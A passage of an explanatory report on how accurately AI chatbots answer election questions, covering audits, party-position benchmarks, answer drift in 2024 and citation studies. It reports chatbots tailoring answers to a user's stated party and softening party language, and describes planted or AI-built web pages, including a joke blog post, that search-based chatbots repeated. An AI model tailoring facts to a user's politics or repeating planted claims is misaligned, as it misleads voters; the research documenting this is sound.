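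The 90% counts an answer as flawed if it failed any of the three checks. An entirely correct description of the US system of government would therefore fail if it cited Global Times. When several tests each have a failure rate of *a*, *b* and *c*, and the failures are independent, the share of answers that fail at least one is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)

With the failure rates for all topics (30%, about 24% and 15%), this comes to 55%, though the rate for each test is below a third.

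If 36% of election answers contained a factual error and 90% failed at least one check, then 54% had no factual error but failed on neutrality or sources. That is 84% of the answers without factual errors, compared with the 35% that the all-topic rates would suggest. Either election answers were far more slanted or badly sourced than other answers, or the source check behind the 90% covered more than foreign state media. *Introducing NewsBench* gives no separate neutrality or sourcing rates for elections that would settle this. It does report that over 45% of all answers cited a commercial source, such as a retailer or a consulting firm, but notes that such citations are not always a problem.

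Mistakes by the judges accumulate in the same way. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 14% disagreement with experts applied independently to each of the three checks and consisted entirely of false alarms. A flawless answer would then fail at least one check 36% of the time (1 − 0.86³). In practice some disagreements will have been missed faults, which make the measured failure rate too low, but a combined result from three imperfect checks is still an unreliable basis for a headline.

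Forum AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reports that Campbell Brown, a former television anchor and head of news at Meta, founded the company with Robbie Goldfarb, who had worked on AI trust and safety there. Forum AI charges a monthly fee to evaluate AI systems and offers AI companies data for training their models on delicate questions. An audit that finds serious faults promotes both services. Its investors include the venture fund of Perplexity, whose rival AI search product was not among the four chatbots tested. Its experts include the former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers and the former House Speaker Kevin McCarthy. Some experts are paid and others hold equity. Anchor Change's author, who repeated the 90% figure, discloses being one of the company's experts.

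None of this makes the accuracy results wrong. ChatGPT ranked first and Gemini second, as they did in the test of voting procedure by de la Fuente and colleagues. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data, and the other three developers did not comment. The 36% is the figure to use for accuracy, as a rough estimate for detailed questions about politics in the news. Gardner's 5% to 11% is probably closer to what voters got when they asked an ordinary question about a candidate in a battleground race.

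### Party positions and the parties' own answers

In some countries, researchers can use voting advice applications (VAAs) as an unusually good source of ground truth on party positions. These questionnaire sites match a voter's answers to party positions by a published rule. The Federal Agency for Civic Education runs Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which uses 38 statements, such as "Germany should continue to support Ukraine militarily". Before the election, the agency sends the statements to the parties, which reply "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" to each and may add a short justification. A researcher can then ask a chatbot where a party stands on the same statement and compare its reply with the party's own.

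In February 2025, days before the German federal election, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues tested two tools built specifically to inform voters (*A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, 2025). Wahl.Chat used OpenAI's GPT-4 and WAHLWEISE used Meta's Llama, and both retrieved passages from party manifestos before answering. The researchers asked each tool 380 questions, covering five parties' positions on all 38 statements in two wordings. The first wording offered "neutral" as an option, and the second asked only whether the party agreed or not.

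Wahl.Chat's answers differed from the parties' official replies in 25% of cases, and WAHLWEISE's differed in 54%. Picking one of the three possible replies at random would be wrong 67% of the time. Wahl.Chat's answers differed most often for the Greens (32%) and least often for the right-wing AfD (21%).

Wahl.Chat matched the parties' positions exactly 75% of the time. Most of its deviations involved "neutral" on one side, and it gave the opposite of the party's position in 21 of 380 cases (5.5%). Its measured accuracy therefore depends on how neutral replies are scored. Wahl-O-Mat's formula gives a full point for the same reply, half a point when only one side is neutral, and nothing for opposites. Wahl.Chat would score about 85% under that formula.

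WAHLWEISE's 54% is harder to interpret, because the researchers counted a refusal or a statement that the tool lacked context as "neutral". Rewording the question also changed the tool's answer from neutral or in favour to opposed for 99 of the 190 combinations of party and statement. The second wording had no "neutral" option, but that cannot explain all of these changes, because some answers contradicted the manifestos. For example, the Social Democrats explicitly supported continued military aid to Ukraine, but WAHLWEISE's answer was first that they had no clear position and then that they disagreed.

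The test is now nearly two years old, and some of the results for Wahl.Chat changed even within that month. The figures also describe two specialised products, so they are not error rates for ChatGPT or Gemini.

Researchers often use Wahl-O-Mat data to test which political positions general chatbots agree with, rather than how accurately they describe the parties' positions. For *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) compiled 418 statements and the replies of 67 parties from 11 elections between 2021 and 2023. They then asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, whether they agreed with each statement. A model can agree with the Greens on most issues and still describe the Christian Democrats' programme correctly. The group's 2025 work did compare models with the parties' own replies and found that the models struggled to place German parties, as Atkinson and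 Saproza report in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a study of party recommendations.

### A 2026 test without web search

Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, tested newer models on how much parties emphasise particular issues. The study covered eight large parties in Japan and South Korea and ten policy issues. It checked the models' answers against data from the Manifesto Project, whose coders split each manifesto into short statements and assign each to a policy category. The share of a manifesto in a category measures how important that subject is to the party, whatever position the party takes.

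Seven models, including Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, answered without searching the web. In one condition, they rated how much a single party emphasised an issue, on a four-level scale from "not really addressed" to "a core priority". In the other, they compared four parties and named those that emphasised the issue most and least. Attia and Chudziak compared the results with the score from giving the same answer every time.

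| Task | Models correct | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Place one party at the exact level | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Place one party within one level | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The models did much better than a fixed guess when comparing parties, but worse than a fixed guess when placing a single party. Attia and Chudziak argue that this is because people constantly write that one party cares more about welfare than another, but seldom say how much of a manifesto is about welfare. Voters may therefore get a more accurate answer by asking "Which of these parties puts most weight on defence?" than by asking "How important is defence to this party?"

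The low placement scores may partly reflect an arbitrary scale. A "core priority" meant more than 10% of the manifesto, but the prompts gave the models only the verbal labels. If a party devotes 8% of its manifesto to welfare, a model that calls welfare a core priority is marked wrong, though many voters would accept the answer. When the researchers put the correct levels for all four parties in the prompt, the placement score rose to 95.6%. This mainly shows that the models could repeat an answer they were given, though the researchers take it as evidence that the models could use the scale and had lacked the facts.

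Claude Sonnet returned a "don't know" response in 54% of cases, while Gemini never did. Gemini was exactly right slightly more often (25.5% against 20.8%), but 44% of its answers were at least two levels off, compared with 3% of Claude's. Ranking the models by correct answers alone would put Gemini ahead, even though its users would have received far more incorrect information.

### Why a position is harder to score than a deadline

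Official pages state registration deadlines, but a party's position often has to be inferred, and the inference can be wrong even when the source is right. For example, one Wahl-O-Mat statement was that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels. The liberal FDP agreed, but Wahl.Chat concluded that the party would probably be opposed, based on its manifesto's references to climate-friendly innovation and openness to different technologies. A human checker who read the same passage without seeing the party's own reply might have accepted that answer.

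Many pledges are vague enough to be read in more than one way. Dormuth and colleagues asked Wahl.Chat whether the Greens wanted to abolish the higher EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It first inferred from the manifesto that they were probably against abolition. Asked again two days later, it answered that the material contained no explicit position. The second answer is arguably more honest, but it would lose marks if the answer key allowed only "agree" or "disagree".

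Researchers without VAA data need another source of ground truth. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes using GPT-4.1 Mini to infer the positions of 15 UK parties from their 2024 manifestos. This method can cover any question, but it relies on a language model to identify party positions, the same task that went wrong with the FDP's heating policy. Other researchers ask political scientists to place parties on a scale. The same answers can look accurate or inaccurate depending on the standard chosen. Attia and Chudziak cite work by Di Leo and colleagues (2025) in which models' placements closely tracked expert surveys but agreed least with coded manifestos.

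Even professional coding of party manifestos can mislead. The Manifesto Project's "Economic Goals" category covers only general economic statements that fit no other category, so a party with a detailed economic programme scores low on it. Models confidently called the economy a core priority for such parties. Attia and Chudziak dropped the category from their main results because its name wrongly suggests that it measures how much a party cares about the economy.

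Positions also change over time. The parties' Wahl-O-Mat replies record what they were prepared to say before one election, and a party may later soften a pledge or vote against it in parliament. Atkinson and Saproza point out that a model that doesn't search will usually miss commitments made during the campaign, because they come after its knowledge cutoff. If a candidate supported a tax in 2024 and opposes it now, an answer that gives only the earlier position is outdated, but one that gives only the latest may omit the change that the voter most wants to know about. Scoring answers fairly requires a date for each position and a rule for how much history an answer should include.

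Questions about local candidates are even harder to answer, because these candidates may have no voting record, manifesto or questionnaire replies. Researchers tend to leave them out. Dormuth and colleagues tested five leading parties, Gardner's study covered battleground races, and Attia and Chudziak excluded minor parties after a pilot showed that models knew little about them. Published accuracy rates for positions therefore mostly describe the best-documented politicians. For a first-time school board candidate, the right answer may be that no public position exists, and scoring this as "neutral" would credit the candidate with a view they never expressed.

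## Why do chatbots get election questions wrong?

A wrong answer can come from the model's training, the search, the pages the search finds, or the way the model turns those pages into an answer. Audits usually count errors without tracing their causes, so people outside the companies can't tell which step caused most wrong answers. A few cases show the cause fairly clearly. One benchmark also removed the search step to test how models handle good and bad evidence.

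### Old rules and old pages

A model that doesn't search the web has no information about events after its knowledge cutoff. For example, the Democratic Party nominated Kamala Harris for president in early August 2024. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without web access, the same questions almost every day that summer and autumn. In September, a typical answer about the candidates' vote shares still described the nominations of Harris and Donald Trump as unconfirmed.

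The training cutoff explains fewer errors than one might expect. PBS reported that four of five chatbots got Nevada's same-day registration wrong in early 2024. The rule dated from 2019, so the models' training text almost certainly included pages that described it. Older pages, and pages about the many states where voters must register weeks ahead, probably outweighed them. Web search doesn't always help. The models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested in June 2026 could search, but five of the six still gave Arizona's old deadline for fixing a mismatched signature.

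A search can also return a page from an earlier election, because election offices and newspapers leave old pages online. In the Washington Post's test of voter guides, Schaul and Duncan found that Google's AI Mode, a chat version of its search engine, listed Representative Steny Hoyer of Maryland as facing an unnamed Republican challenger, although Hoyer had announced his retirement in January 2026. The error could have come from an article about a previous race or from the model's training text, which covers decades of Hoyer's campaigns. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. The cause of this error is also unclear. Claude may have taken the dates from an old page or a page about another state, or it may have produced them without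 using a page.

### Addresses and candidate lists

To find a voter's congressional district, software has to convert the address into coordinates and check which district contains that point. A chatbot that only predicts text does neither, and few web pages state the district of a particular house. District boundaries also change. Texas and California, for example, both adopted new House maps in 2025.

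Schaul and Duncan's test used an address in every US county. Of the guides that named a district, 22% named the wrong one. Counting guides that named none, about 41% had the right district. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ each gave a wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, mainly because they usually named no district.

The Hoyer error began when AI Mode placed an address from Maryland's 4th district in the 5th, which Hoyer represented.

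Chatbots also put real candidates in the wrong contest. For an address in Wyoming, Claude wrote "Here's what I can confirm" and listed Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as opponents for the US Senate. Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. The model probably took the names from an accurate source and then assigned them to the wrong office. Alexa listed Chuck Schumer's Senate seat as up for election in 2026, which the six-year cycle rules out. If Alexa relies on established sources such as the Associated Press, as Amazon said, good sources did not prevent the mistake.

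Other candidate lists are wrong because the facts are still changing. When the States United Democracy Center asked about the Arizona governor's race in early 2026, filing was still open, and any list could have been out of date within a week. Even a presidential ticket can change late. Joe Biden left the 2024 race on 21 July, after Cen and colleagues had written their questions, and they had to add Harris to the survey two days later.

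### Data voids and planted pages

A data void is a topic on which little reliable text exists, so searches turn up poor or planted pages. Many local races are data voids. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) describes how Ben Torres Ezrick, who had held senior jobs at Google and the video platform Rumble, sent AI agents across the web to compile profiles of thousands of candidates. He built his site, the Ballot Brief, partly for chatbots to read. By his own data, Microsoft's AI systems referred to it more than 680,000 times in 30 days.

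The site merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile. It also credited Senator Jon Husted of Ohio with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the error in an answer to the Post. ChatGPT gave the wrong congressional district for an address in Burke County, Georgia, because it relied on myvotega.com, a small site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. Its owner corrected the page after the Post's enquiry.

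Such sites may do well because they put every candidate and issue on one page, which looks like the answer a voter has asked for. The founder of Smarter.Vote, another AI-built site, thinks chatbots favour his site because it cites its sources. His guess is plausible, and if it is right, chatbots favour sites that look carefully sourced, whether or not the content is accurate.

One reason ChatGPT lacked better sources was that Ballotpedia, an established election reference site with about 90 staff, had been blocking it because of faulty security settings. Ballotpedia lifted the block in October 2026, at about the time the Post shared its findings with OpenAI. The Ballot Brief then fell from 22% of ChatGPT's answers to 4%. The drop may have happened because OpenAI demoted the site or because ChatGPT regained access to a better one. Claude, by contrast, relied on nonprofit voter guides in the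 Post's first round of tests but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second.

Chatbots sometimes draw on pages made to persuade. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) reports that ChatGPT's responses picked up sites of unknown origin that target key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Both companies' systems draw on the same web, so the difference probably comes from how they choose sources. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) summarises a Politico Magazine article by two news researchers, who found leading chatbots citing partisan websites and presenting their talking points as neutral summaries. Even an accurate partisan page is likely to leave out facts that hurt its side.

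Chatbots can also cite state-run media even when better sources are available. In Forum AI's test, Claude cited Global Times on the US form of government, a subject that many reliable pages cover.

### Taking the search away: the Polistemics benchmark

When a chatbot misstates a party's position, its search may have found a bad page or the model may have misread a good one. To separate these causes, the benchmark *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, July 2026) gave models the evidence directly and varied its quality.

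The researchers took parties' positions and written justifications from Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and its Dutch counterpart, StemWijzer, for the two countries' 2025 national elections. This gave 485 combinations of party and policy statement, covering seven German and eight Dutch parties. An LLM rewrote each justification as a passage of four to six sentences that began by stating whether the party supported the measure. The researchers then asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash for the party's position, and told them to say so if the passage didn't contain the answer.

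| Evidence given to the model | How the researchers prepared it | Average score, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | One passage stating the position | 97% |
| Buried | The same passage among four similar but irrelevant ones | Within 1 point of 97% |
| Replaced | An opposing party's position under the original party's name | Within 1 point of 97% |
| Removed | No passage | 86% |
| Vague | A rewritten passage that hides the position | 85% |
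| Contradicted | The original passage plus one stating the opposite | 80% |

For the contradicted condition, the researchers wanted a conflict that looked plausible, so they borrowed the opposing passage from the most similar party that disagreed on the issue. For the replaced condition, they used the least similar one. They measured the distance between parties *P* and *Q* over *N* shared statements as

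*D*(*P*, *Q*) = (1/*N*) Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

where *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the two parties' positions on statement *i*, with 0 for disagree, 0.5 for neutral and 1 for agree.

The scores combine three traits:

- Faithfulness: the answer represents the passage accurately, without inventing or distorting anything.
- Impartiality: the answer neither praises nor criticises the position, adds no charged language, doesn't tone down the party's own, and doesn't present the party's opinions as facts.
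- Epistemic calibration: the answer is definite when the evidence is clear, and otherwise states what the evidence leaves open.

Three smaller LLMs judged each answer using yes-or-no questions, and the majority verdict counted. No human checked the verdicts. The score for each condition is the average of the three trait scores, or the calibration score alone when there is no passage.

Averaging the three traits makes the weak results look better. With contradictory evidence, the average was 80%. Impartiality was 98% overall, and if it was about the same with contradictory evidence, the other two traits would have averaged about 71% ((3 × 80 − 98) / 2). GPT and Qwen often presented the position in the first German passage as settled, while Claude mentioned both positions without fully covering either. The first passage tended to hold the party's real position, so the models may have been following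 their training rather than the order of the text. The preference for the first passage did not appear in the Dutch test.

When the evidence was vague, 39% of the German answers did not say that the passage left the position unclear, and 24% contained claims that were not in the passage. Wahl.Chat made a similar error in 2025 with the Greens' position on Chinese car tariffs.

In the removed condition, where the evidence was missing, GPT always declined to give a position. Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged the gap but often gave a position anyway. In those cases, the position matched the party's real one 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen. Peters and colleagues count these answers as failures, but many voters would prefer an answer that is right 93% of the time, and clearly labelled as unsourced, to no answer. However, the elections took place close to the models' knowledge cutoffs,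 and the answers would probably be less accurate for a party that had since changed its position.

The models scored high on faithfulness even when the evidence was replaced with a passage that attributed to a party the opposite of its real position. They passed by reporting what the passage stated, and did so almost as reliably as with true passages. A model that sticks closely to its sources therefore offers little protection when a search returns a planted page with false claims.

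The models also softened the parties' language. GPT did this most in the German test, and the right-wing AfD and the left-wing Die Linke were among the parties most affected. When the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A", GPT's answers kept more of the original intensity. This effect was largest for the AfD and barely visible for the Social Democrats. Only the names had changed, so they must have affected how GPT paraphrased the passages. Hiding the names made little other difference when the evidence was clear. When the evidence was vague, it slightly improved faithfulness and calibration for most parties but lowered GPT's and Qwen's scores for BSW, one of Germany's newer parties.

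The total amount of softening is less certain. The rewriting step had roughly doubled the frequency of words such as "radical" and "massive", so some of the softening may have undone that exaggeration. The judges also disagreed more about softening than about any other aspect of impartiality. Having the models answer in English also narrowed the differences between the German parties. In the Dutch test, switching to English had a similar effect, about half as strong, but hiding the names did not.

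The ranking of models and conditions was the same in both countries, which makes the main result more convincing. But 97% is a best case, because real manifestos seldom open with a plain answer to the voter's question.

### How answers shifted in 2024

Chatbots' answers can also change when the facts have not. Cen and colleagues documented this during the 2024 US presidential campaign, with models that are now obsolete. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for a total of 12,606 prompts. From 23 July to 12 November, they put about 80% of the prompts to 12 models almost every day. They used the rest, which were about the models themselves, once a week. Eight of the models had no web access. The other four were a Perplexity model and versions of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini that the researchers had connected to Google search.

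To compare thousands of free-text answers, they converted each into a vector, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how far each day's vector **u** was from the average vector **v** for the same question and model:

1 − (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

The result is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and grows as the answers diverge. It measures how much an answer changed, but not whether it was right.

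Some models' answers changed suddenly and stayed that way. GPT-4o's answers shifted on 2 October, when OpenAI replaced the version behind that name. Several Claude and GPT models also shifted together on 3 September, which Cen and colleagues could not explain. A change in the research software seems more likely than two rival companies changing several models on the same day, especially since the researchers had fixed the versions of at least two of the Claude models.

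The differences in content were mostly small. On 23 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's forecast of opinion about Harris referred to "a net unfavorable rating". The next day, the equivalent sentence referred to "the challenges she faces in public perception". Answers from models without web access also changed from day to day, although the researchers had set randomness to zero.

Answers also changed when the researchers added descriptions of the user, such as "I am a Republican" or "I am Hispanic", to the questions. When asked about the health care debate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet began with expanded access and affordability for a self-described Democrat, but with Republican priorities such as less government involvement for a Republican. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers changed most with the user's identity, and GPT-4's generally changed least. Answers about candidates varied more than answers about the election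 process, so a voter's stated politics probably affect an answer about Harris more than one about a registration deadline.

The researchers used developer interfaces rather than consumer apps and cut answers off after 128 tokens (roughly 100 words). Some models with search hit that limit before they reached the answer, which accounts for some of the apparent shifts.

### Which causes are likely to last

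Bot Mutiny reports that accuracy in the study Gardner published depended more on the chatbot than on the question. All seven chatbots had the same laws to report and much the same web to draw on, so a large part of the error must come from how companies build them, which companies can fix. District lookup is the easiest error to fix, since a chatbot can pass the address to an official database instead of guessing. Chatbots should stop giving most outdated rules if they search the web for every question about procedure and prefer current official pages. OpenAI and Anthropic's arrangements with Democracy Works are a step in this direction, though they did not prevent the errors in the Post's voter guides.

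Planted and AI-written pages will be harder to eliminate. A company can demote a site once someone reports it, but a new one is cheap to build. Google appears to have avoided the fake local news sites, which suggests that better source selection can reduce the problem.

Other errors come from gaps in the record. No final candidate list exists before filing closes, and a court can change a rule the day after a chatbot gives it correctly. Parties sometimes keep a pledge deliberately vague, and many local candidates have never published a position on the issues a voter cares about. Even a more capable model cannot retrieve a position that nobody has taken. It can only make clear that the matter is open and who will decide it, which the models in the Polistemics test often did not do when the evidence was vague or contradictory.

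## Do the cited sources support the answers?

A link beside a sentence looks like a footnote, but how closely the two are connected depends on how the product attached the link.

### How a link comes to stand beside a sentence

Companies can attach links in two main ways, and they seldom disclose which one a product uses. In one, the software numbers the passages a search found and instructs the model to write the matching number after each sentence. The product then turns the numbers into links. The model predicts these numbers the same way it predicts the rest of the text, so it can put one passage's number after a sentence that came from another passage or from its training.

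Alternatively, the model can write the answer first, and separate software can then look for a page to go with each sentence. The software might convert sentences and passages into vectors, as Cen and colleagues did to compare answers, and pick the closest match. But the closest match may not support the sentence. "The deadline is 5 October" and "The deadline is 13 October" would have very similar vectors, although they contradict each other.

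A chatbot that has not searched the web can still piece together a web address from patterns in its training text. Addresses on government sites tend to look alike, so an invented one can be convincing.

### Four ways a citation can fail

The simplest failure is a dead link. The model may have invented the address, or the site's owner may have removed a page that once supported the claim, so a dead link does not prove that the model made something up.

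An answer can also cite a real page that does not support it. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 New York Times article reprinted by the Miami Herald, reports that when someone asked Google when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the AI Overview answered 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. The three links led to Facebook photos with no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. In another case, the AI Overview linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of inductees, which includes the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

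A cited page can also support an answer and still be unreliable. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC technology podcast, published a blog post in which he won an invented hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google's answer ranked him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating and cited his victory. The answer would have passed a test of source support because the page contained the claim. The same problem can arise in an election. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that a Russia-linked fake video accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The video appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims.

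Finally, a cited page may support a claim that the model got from somewhere else. For example, a chatbot may produce a registration deadline from its training data, and separate software may then find a county page with the same date and link to it. The voter can confirm the date, but the link wrongly suggests that the chatbot got it from that page. Nearby sentences may also come from training data and have no page to support them. Outsiders can rarely detect this because they do not see the text that the company's software gave the model.

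### Citation recall and precision

Researchers can summarise how well links support an answer with two measures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims that at least one cited page supports. Citation precision is the share of its links that support the claim they are attached to:

recall = supported claims / all claims

precision = supporting links / all links

Consider an imaginary answer about voting by post, which makes five claims and gives six links.

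| Claim | Links | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Any registered voter can vote by post | State site, county site | Both pages state this |
| Applications close on 27 October | County site | The page states this |
| Ballots must arrive by 8 p.m. on election day | State site | The page states this |
| Voters can track their ballots online | News story | The story does not mention tracking |
| Voters have five days to fix a missing signature | Another state's site | The rule is for the other state |

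Three of the five claims have support, so recall is 60%. Four of the six links support their claims, so precision is 67%. If the company deleted the two bad links, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 60% and the text of the answer would be the same.

Neither measure shows whether the claims are true. The tracking claim could be correct even though the news story doesn't mention it. The application deadline could be wrong if the county has not updated its page, and an answer copied faithfully from an outdated page would still score 100% on both measures.

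The scores also depend on how researchers divide an answer into claims and how much support they require for each one. "Ballots must arrive by 8 p.m. on election day" could count as one claim or two. If it counts as one and the cited page confirms the day but not the hour, a strict checker would mark it as unsupported, while a lenient one might accept it.

### Google's AI Overviews, October 2025 and February 2026

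Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* reports that AI search tools invented links and cited copies of articles rather than the originals. A 2025 study in Nature Communications, described in Everything PR News' *The Citation Accuracy Crisis*, found that about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search were not supported by the pages it linked to.

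The New York Times asked Oumi, a company that builds tools for developing AI models, to test Google's AI Overviews. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions that OpenAI compiled. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google answered the most complex questions with Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%.

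Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes how the company checked the links. Most links pointed to a specific fragment of text within a page, and Oumi's software collected these fragments. Oumi used OpenAI's GPT-5 to assess whether each answer was correct, and its own model, HallOumi++, to assess whether the cited material supported each claim. It excluded any answer with another type of link or a fragment it could not find, which left 1,609 of the Gemini 3 answers.

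Of those 1,609 answers, 39% were correct with every claim supported, 52% were correct but had at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were wrong. "Correct" refers only to the question asked, so an answer could give the right date and still contain a false detail. The cited sources supported 67% of the 4,876 claims in the answers (the citation recall). The test did not measure precision.

A recall of 67% is compatible with only 39% of answers being correct and fully supported, because the answers averaged three claims each and every claim needs support. If each claim had an independent 67% chance of support, only about 30% of three-claim answers would be fully supported (0.67³). The actual share was higher, probably because unsupported claims cluster in certain answers and because some answers made only one or two claims.

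The most widely quoted results, 37% and 56%, come from a much smaller comparison. Webb found 158 questions for which the company had usable answers and citations from both versions of Gemini.

| Result for the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 11% | 6% |
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with an unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |

The newspaper article presents 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, but each column adds up to 100% only if the figures are shares of all 158 answers. As shares of the correct answers, they become 42% (37/89) and 60% (56/94). Even with so few questions, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

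So Google's answers became more accurate, but their sources supported them less well. Webb suggests that newer models that reason before answering may invent more. Alternatively, Gemini 3 may have added more side details, since one unsupported detail is enough to move an answer into the bottom row. The published figures for the 158 questions don't include the number of claims, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

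Webb calls the unsupported third of claims hallucinated, which is misleading if readers take that to mean false. HallOumi++ compared each claim only with the page's title, its address and the linked fragment, so a claim could fail even if the next paragraph on the page confirmed it. Google's software may also have given the model other text from the page, or pages that the answer did not list. The cited pages, read in full, probably support somewhat more than 67% of the claims.

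The judge also adds uncertainty, because Oumi has an interest in showing that its product finds faults. Oumi's staff checked 25 correct answers by hand and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. These results are reassuring, but the sample is small.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a corrected version that Google built, which answers the first objection but not the second. SimpleQA consists of hard trivia, and it may be much easier to correctly cite an election office's page on registration than a source for an obscure museum's opening date. The States United Democracy Center also found that in February 2026 Google was replacing many election summaries with plain lists of links. The test is good evidence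 that the sources cited in a correct AI summary often don't fully support it, but its percentages should not be applied directly to election questions.

### The Brennan Center's test of election conspiracy theories

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, tested language models' answers about elections and published its findings in a brief in August 2026. Half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. One in three had a factual error, and one in three had broken links or misleading citations. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the brief, discusses the findings in an interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026).

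The chatbots were responding to false claims about elections rather than ordinary questions about how to vote. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, explains that the researchers drew on the profiles and social media feeds of people who deny election results. They gave six chatbots false claims about topics such as rigged voting machines and noncitizen voting, then pressed them to agree. All six rejected the claims every time, and the errors were in the details of their rebuttals. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing a single election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

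Norden told Hendrix that many of the broken links led to pages of the Department of Justice and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, and that many had stopped working because the Trump administration had taken the pages down. In those cases the chatbot had named a real official source, though the voter could no longer read it. Norden also raised the possibility that a formerly reliable agency might publish false information and chatbots might keep citing it.

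The three published fractions allow a rough estimate of how often errors and bad citations occurred together. If a third of responses had a factual error, a third had a bad citation and half had at least one of these faults, the share with both is

1/3 + 1/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

About half of the responses with a bad citation therefore also contained a factual error (1/6 out of 1/3), compared with about a quarter of the other responses (1/6 out of 2/3). These fractions are heavily rounded, so the real difference could be much larger or smaller.

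### News answers in 18 countries

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is the largest of these studies to rely on human judges. In late May and early June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions. They worked in 14 languages and rated 2,709 responses for accuracy, sourcing, context and the handling of opinion.

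At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of responses. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of responses, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%. Sourcing problems included claims that the cited page did not support, as well as responses with no sources and unverifiable attributions.

| Chatbot | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
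|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounted for more than half of the serious sourcing problems. The other three products had an average rate of 18%, so the overall rate of 31% is a poor guide to any of the four.

When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini gave one of its worst responses, presenting lines from a satirical radio segment as fact. Its link for the segment led to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph that contained none of the information. Gemini also referred to a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled Le Monde article, so even a persistent reader could not have found the claim's source.

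The design probably made sourcing look worse than it would in ordinary use. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which could lead a chatbot to attribute something to Radio France even when it could not find a relevant Radio France report. The judges may also have been biased against AI, since they worked for the organisations whose material the chatbots were using, and those broadcasters want regulators to act. But journalists are well placed to notice when a chatbot misquotes their own reports, and a general bias against AI would not easily explain the large differences between products.

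The share of BBC responses with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round, which the BBC ran by itself, to 37% in this one. The second round used free consumer versions, which are unlikely to be better than paid ones, so at least some of the improvement is probably real. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports interest in repeating the research regularly. The existing figures describe products from mid-2025, and companies have since replaced the models behind them.

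The tests by Oumi, the Brennan Center and the broadcasters all produced a figure of about one third, largely by coincidence. Oumi's figure is a share of individual claims, including harmless details. The other two are shares of whole responses, and the broadcasters counted only problems that a journalist considered significant. An answer with ten claims could have three unsupported ones and still pass the broadcasters' test if none of the three was significant.

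### How much links reveal about accuracy

A long list of links is a poor guide to whether a chatbot's answer about an election is right. In a test by de la Fuente and colleagues, Gemini cited far more pages than GPT-5.5 but was no more accurate. A chatbot can add links without checking its answer any further, and several of the linked sites may have copied the same mistake from one another.

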